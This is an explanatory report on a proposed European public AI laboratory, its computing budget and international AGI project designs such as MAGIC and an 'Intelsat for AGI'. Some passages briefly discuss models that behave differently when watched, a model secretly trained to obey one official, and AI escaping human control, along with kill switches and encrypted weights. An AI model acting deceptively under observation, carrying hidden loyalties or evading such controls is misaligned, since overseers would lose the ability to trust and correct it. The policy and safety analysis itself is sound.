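One hundred million processor-hours equals about 11,400 processors running constantly for a year. That is less than 6% of the 200,000 processors in Colossus, the Memphis data centre that xAI was using in March 2025, and less than half the number in the smallest planned gigafactory.

The number of calculations depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a typical large training run might achieve 40% of this. A year's allotment would then provide

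100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Use of computing | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training BLOOM, 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Training Apertus, 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One year of EFAI's public computing, if the states approve it | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Training Grok 4, 2025, as Epoch AI estimates | 5 × 10²⁶ |

By this measure, EFAI would be far better equipped than earlier joint projects in Europe. Its yearly allotment could train Apertus about 22 times. EFAI would still need about three and a half years to match the number of operations xAI used for Grok 4. GPT-5 took less than a seventh as many, so in principle EFAI could train a model on that scale within a year.

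But a laboratory needs most of its computing for experiments. If EFAI spent a fifth of its yearly hours on one final training run, that run would use 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, over four times as many as Apertus but only about 6% of Grok 4's. Newer chips would raise these figures in proportion to their speed.

A large conventional training run also needs its processors in the same place at the same time. With 50,000 processors in one data centre, the laboratory could use its 100 million hours in 83 days. If each of the seven states instead supplied an equal share throughout the year, each site would have only about 1,600 processors. Libnanews reports that the founders have not named the sites or said how they will divide the hours. Separate sites would suit many small experiments but not one large conventional run.

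In-kind contributions may cause less trouble here than they did at ITER. If one country delivers its processor time late, the laboratory can carry on with the rest, whereas ITER could not finish its vacuum vessel with a sector missing. If countries contribute different machines, engineers may still have to adapt the same program to chips from Nvidia and AMD.

### Too small and too late?

EFAI cannot win a race to build the most capable general model with these resources. Hürriyet Daily News reports that President Macron said of AI that "we want to win this race" at the conference where the founders launched EFAI. But he was speaking about Europe's whole effort, including commercial projects by companies such as Mistral and Airbus.

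The gap may also widen. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* states that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. If that continues, a laboratory's fixed budget will cover one-twelfth as much of that cost after two years as it does now. The public computing under study for EFAI would stay at 100 million hours a year for five years, though the states could replace old chips with faster ones.

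Europe has also moved slowly. *Frontier AI initiative* describes a plan by France, Germany and the Commission to launch a public-private non-profit, the "European Frontier AI Initiative", in the first quarter of 2026. EFAI looks like the same plan with a slightly different name and five more states. If so, the launch came at least eight months late, and operations will begin more than a year after the original launch date. The founders still have to appoint a director, create two legal bodies and reserve the computing time, and each country has to approve its participation. CERN took longer to set up, but it did not have rivals releasing new machines every few months.

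Non-profit status does not guarantee independence from competition either. The Centre for Future Generations argues that this status would protect researchers from pressure to "release or perish" and let them try ideas that companies neglect. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, with $1 billion in pledges. Donors paid only a small part of that, and in 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm to raise more money for computing. A state-owned laboratory would be harder to convert, but its directors would face the same temptation if they decided they had to match the leading companies.

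### Research that does not need the lead

The best reply to these objections is that a public laboratory can do research that benefits everyone but earns too little for any one company to pursue, without having to build the leading model. The structural-genomics consortia did much the same when they worked on unfashionable proteins.

Safety research is a strong candidate because so much of its benefit goes to other developers and the public. Much of this research can use open-weight models, which researchers would not have to pay to train. They could look inside such a model to find out why it gives false answers, or test whether it behaves differently when it detects that someone is watching. EFAI's yearly allotment could give each of 100 teams a million processor-hours, about as many as France contributed to all of BLOOM, and on faster chips. The teams could try different approaches and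 publish their failures.

This reply has limits because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, and companies could stop releasing the weights that researchers depend on. Companies might let the laboratory test their closed models, but they could withdraw that access too unless a law or contract prevented it.

It also fits EFAI less well than it fits the CFG design. The research areas that Libnanews and Super Express report do not include safety, although the laboratory's director could add it. World models are not obviously neglected, since Google DeepMind and Nvidia already work on them. The Centre for Future Generations recommended a narrower mission of making models that people can understand and control. It cites a Deloitte finding that organisations which trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it, and expects more trustworthy models to sell better. The finding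 is weak evidence because organisations may come to trust AI by using it. However, the case for the narrower mission does not depend on sales.

If the laboratory finds a better way to control models, it will have to persuade companies to use it. Publishing the method makes that easier, though a company may still ignore a method that slows down its product.

### A laboratory or an inspection agency?

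A joint laboratory such as EFAI can build its own models carefully, but it cannot make OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek do the same. People who worry mainly about this think states should copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rather than CERN. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An equivalent for AI could check how much computing power a company uses, whether it has tested its models, and whether it has paused when it says it has.

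The inspectors would do more for safety than a joint laboratory if companies let them in. But most of the leading companies are in the United States and China, and Europe cannot send inspectors to their data centres without those governments' agreement. The laboratory is the easier project because the seven states can set it up without anyone else's permission.

Governments can also combine inspection with joint research. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, Europe's nuclear community, provided for inspectors and for a joint research centre, which still develops methods for measuring nuclear material. A public AI laboratory could similarly invent ways to verify a company's claims without revealing its secrets. It could also train inspectors who have built large models themselves, so that an agency would not have to hire all its experts from the companies it inspects.

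An organisation that both built and inspected AI models would have a conflict of interest. It might judge its own models leniently, and rivals would hesitate to show it their methods. The inspectors would need separate management and strict rules about what information they could share with the laboratory.

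## Proposals for a single international AGI project

EFAI would add one laboratory to those that already exist. Other proposals would have governments build AGI in a single international project, and some would forbid anyone else from building it.

### Four designs

The strictest design is MAGIC, short for Multilateral (or Multinational) AGI Consortium. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one secure facility for training models using more than a set amount of computing power. A global moratorium would ban such training everywhere else, and members would monitor the hardware it requires. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, add an isolated computer network, security clearances and strict rules on access. According to a 2023 article in Time, MAGIC would share its breakthroughs with the outside world only after showing they were safe,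 and most AI research could continue elsewhere as before.

The article gives CERN as a precedent, but CERN must publish its results and has never had the right to stop anyone else from building an accelerator. MAGIC would be closer to the Manhattan Project in its secrecy.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a much looser body, the Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would buy, fund or develop advanced models and supply them to countries that cannot afford to build their own. Other developers would continue their own work. The Collaborative might still improve safety, because governments could offer access to its models as a reward for accepting safety rules. Experts could also use the models to find and repair weak points in power grids or hospitals before attackers found them.

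However, a model that can find weak points for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Ho and colleagues therefore think the Collaborative might have to restrict the movement of model weights and exclude states that are likely to misuse them. They doubt whether it could both spread powerful models widely and keep them under control.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. He bases it on the F-35 fighter program, which the United States ran with several allies and which he admits became notorious for delays and overspending. The American government would make the decisions after consulting the other members, who could leave if they were unhappy. The partnership would begin with a single pilot AI model, trained in the United States. If that went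 well, chip companies would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time, so independent developers would fall behind even without a law against them.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after an organisation that ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than would otherwise happen.

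MacAskill's proposal would make AGI arrive sooner. He accepts this in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project stop for months when the work becomes dangerous. As in Aschenbrenner's plan, the extra safety depends on leaders who are willing to stop once they are ahead.

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. That limit is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and EFAI would need seven years of its proposed public computing to reach it. Countries outside the project that kept to the limit would get access to its models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Those that exceeded it would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder. MacAskill also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

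| Design | Members | Could others build frontier models? | Who would hold the weights | How members would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Countries that sign the treaty | No | One secure facility | A worldwide limit on training and monitoring of hardware |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | A broad group of governments and companies | Yes | The Collaborative, with limits on moving them | Access to models for those who follow safety rules |
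| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Yes, but with fewer of the best chips | The partnership, or licensed bodies in member countries under inspection | Control of chip sales |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other countries and companies | Only with approval | All founders, each with one part of an encrypted copy | Benefits for countries that comply and a trade ban on those that do not |

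MAGIC would end the race if every capable country obeyed the ban. If one country trained a model in secret, it would be competing against a project that was deliberately moving slowly. The allied partnership and Intelsat for AGI assume that some countries will not join, so they rely on a large lead instead.

### What Intelsat did

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount the history of the original Intelsat in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In May 1961 President Kennedy publicly committed the United States to a global system of communications satellites. The country had the technology and money to build one alone, and its allies had not pressed for a share.

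The US government chose a joint system mainly to win support in developing countries during the Cold War. Other countries would in any case have to build ground stations or let Americans build them. The government also feared that AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. European governments considered a rival network but realised they lacked the technology. They joined to get access to American know-how and some say in how the system worked.

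Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962. In August 1964, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed a temporary agreement to set up Intelsat. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites. A member's firms could expect contracts in proportion to the member's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. ITER's members, by contrast, divided the work among themselves in advance.

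Each member had votes in proportion to its investment, which was set by its expected use of the system, as estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that it would always have at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without US support. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed allies with another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, this extra requirement fell from 12.5% to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

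Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. This was much faster than ITER. But the first launch is weak evidence of how fast joint management is, since COMSAT had ordered that satellite before the allies signed. MacAskill and Hadshar think letting AT&T build the system would probably have been the quickest way to get an international one, though not a global one. On their account, governments gave up some speed to get a system that served poorer countries too.

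The negotiations were quick because few countries took part, the United States was in a hurry, and the temporary agreement postponed the hardest questions. Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and it took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

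The comparison between Intelsat and an AGI project is weak in several places. American engineers had launched a communications satellite in 1958, before anyone proposed Intelsat, whereas nobody has built AGI or shown how to control it. The American government also owned the only Western rockets that could launch a satellite, so companies needed its cooperation, but private companies own almost all the chips that train AI.

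Military use is a bigger obstacle. The United States could share civilian satellites fairly safely because the armed forces had their own classified ones. An AGI that can do civilian research can probably also plan a cyberattack, so sharing it would also give other countries a weapon.

The United States also depends more on its allies than it did in 1964. It needs chips from TSMC in Taiwan, which needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Allies could therefore ask for better terms than Intelsat gave them, although the talks might take longer.

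The temporary agreement may be the riskiest feature to copy. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could safely wait for a better deal. MacAskill's treaty could leave the permanent terms unsettled until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. If AGI made the United States far more powerful in the meantime, the other members might have no way to make it renegotiate.

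### Counting the votes

MacAskill wants the United States to control everyday decisions but to need its partners' support for the most important ones, such as what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

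Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two-thirds. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67%, barely above the 66.7% required. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares of about 1.9% each and one of them refused, the rest would have only 65.1% and would need support from a country outside the founding group.

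But companies and individuals would not get votes, so every share they bought would reduce the total number of votes and increase the weight of the American ones.

| Shares with votes | Total votes | American share | All founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except 10 points that companies own | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except 23 points that companies own | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
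| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States, with 52 votes, would reach two-thirds by itself once the total fell to 78. This would happen if companies and individuals bought at least 22 of the 23 points on sale, and it would also be the case at the start, before any were sold. The last row applies if the 10% for countries in good standing also carries no votes, which the proposal leaves unclear.

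A second condition prevents this by requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, however many shares they own. The United States would need five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block a decision. With equal shares, those four might own only 7.5% of the project.

However, this condition appears only in MacAskill's summary of the voting rules. His draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes and does not mention the number of founders, so the United States could in some cases make every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. Anyone using the draft as a model would need to add the condition about founders.

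Voting rules also matter only while members obey them. MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the project's data centres, half of which would be on its soil, once AGI existed. He suggests kill switches that all the founders' leaders could use, and encrypting the model's weights so that six of the nine founders would have to act together to decrypt them. These measures would be harder to ignore than a vote, but he is not sure that the encryption is technically feasible. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building might copy them then. If any one leader could use the kill switches alone, any of the nine governments could halt the project during an unrelated dispute.

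### Should Western projects merge?

These proposals assume that one project would be better than several. Hadshar and Tom Davidson question that assumption in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The single project they consider would come from merging the leading developers, most of them American, or from shutting down all but one.

A merged project could use everyone's chips. If the largest developer has half of all Western computing for frontier AI, a merger would double what it can use. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, doubling the leader's resources would provide a one-time gain equal to six to seven months of growth. Google took eight months after merging its two laboratories to release their first joint model, so the reorganisation could use up the whole gain.

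Hadshar and Davidson also expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. They do not know whether the extra computing power would make up for this.

China's response could matter more. If the merger increased the American lead, the United States would have more room to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off American access to its chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause when a pause was needed.

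The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to protect and could get more help from government security agencies. If four companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping their weights safe, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or 66%. A single project could therefore be less secure than each of the four companies and still make a theft less likely overall. But it would also be a more valuable target, and rivals might attack it sooner and with greater effort. Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger would do more to keep weights from criminals and smaller states than from China, which could devote great resources to stealing them.

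The main objection to these proposals is that they would concentrate power. When several companies have similar models, they compete to sell them, so the public gets access to AI close to the best available. A single project could keep its best models to itself. Someone inside could also more easily train a model to secretly obey one official, because few outsiders would have the skill or the reason to discover it. In the extreme case, a small group could use such a model to seize power permanently.

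A charter could limit the project's powers and require it to sell access to its models. But the people in control might later ignore it, whereas competing companies have to sell their models to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

They conclude that merging is "probably net bad" but stress that they are very unsure. Their judgement assumes that governments can regulate competing companies reasonably well and that the chance of AI escaping human control is below 10%. Readers who think governments can't regulate the companies, or that the risk of losing control is much higher, could accept most of the analysis and still favour a merger.

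MacAskill, though he works at the same organisation, leans towards an international project. He wants several governments to share control, which would make it harder for any one of them to become a dictatorship. His arguments are strongest when the alternative is a project run by the American government alone. When he compares an international project with well-regulated private companies, he too worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power.

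Hadshar and Davidson disagree with some people's view that the debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one developer anyway. They argue that high costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. For example, if training AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the market, earn $125 billion each and still make a profit.

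### The case for fewer projects

One reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that every additional project is another chance to build something catastrophic. If five projects each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Adding teams increases the risk when a single failure is enough to do the damage, as with ITER's suppliers.

The calculation may exaggerate the advantage of merging, because the risk comes from the models rather than the organisations that own them. A single project that builds five generations of AI also runs the risk five times. The failures may not be independent. If all five companies use the same flawed method, they may all fail together, and a merged project using that method would fail too. The argument for merging is strongest if the merged project builds fewer dangerous models or has more time to test each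 one.

Other critics believe that Hadshar and Davidson underestimate how much a merger would slow AI development. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions, and a badly managed project could waste a huge amount of computing power. Some people who fear AGI see the slowdown as the best reason to merge.

Such a delay would help only if competitors slowed down too. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind, so a merger that delayed the West by a year could eliminate its lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that would make both sides less careful. People who want a merger to slow AI down therefore also need an agreement with China.

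The security argument for a merged project also depends on how merging affects speed. If a merged project would reach a dangerous capability in two years and separate companies would need three, the merged project has a year less to prepare its defences. It may be better protected than the companies on any given date, but less protected when it reaches that capability than they would be a year later.

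Some proposals fall between one project and many. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favours a coalition of several laboratories that develop AGI under common rules. For instance, they might start similar training runs at the same time on their own computers, share what they learn about safety, and wait for one another before taking the next step. No laboratory would then have the most advanced AI to itself, and each could check the others' results, as the ATLAS and CMS experiments do at CERN. However, the coalition would duplicate some work, and model weights could be stolen from more places. It would also need inspectors to make sure that no laboratory secretly moved ahead.

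Hadshar and Davidson suggest another compromise, in which a central project does only the initial training and safety tests. Private companies would then adapt somewhat less advanced models and compete to sell them. This would keep AI products affordable and varied, although one organisation would still control the most capable model.

### Could governments agree?

Belfield compares his proposed partnership between allied countries with AGI development by private companies or by a single country. Using his own judgement, he ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and two other qualities, but last for feasibility. He also expects the necessary security to slow research and put off staff, who might have to work in windowless rooms and get permission to travel.

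Funding the project would be difficult for every country except perhaps the United States. MacAskill expects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the founding countries in his proposal would invest in proportion to their shares. The eight smaller founders would together owe $150 billion for a single run of that size. Two of them, Germany and the Netherlands, also helped launch EFAI, which has less than €2 billion over five years.

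The American government would also have to want partners. Allies can offer it money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and they could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or build a rival project together. Belfield doubts the threat of a rival project is very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. American companies might resist too, since any that did not win the contract would have to stop training frontier models. MacAskill thinks a sudden change in political opinion could make his plan possible, and he wants a detailed version ready if that happens. However, Forethought does not plan to take most of this work further, according to its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

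MAGIC would also need China, and the US and Chinese governments have only started to talk. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They match closely, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

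According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to reveal. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

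Joint development by the United States and China is not on the agenda. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists predict a system for reporting accidents but no technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, and Trump does not want to share American technology with it.

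Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each country would first need a system that made its leading companies report serious accidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which accidents to tell each other about. To enforce a ban like MAGIC's, each country would also have to let foreign inspectors check its data centres for secret training runs.
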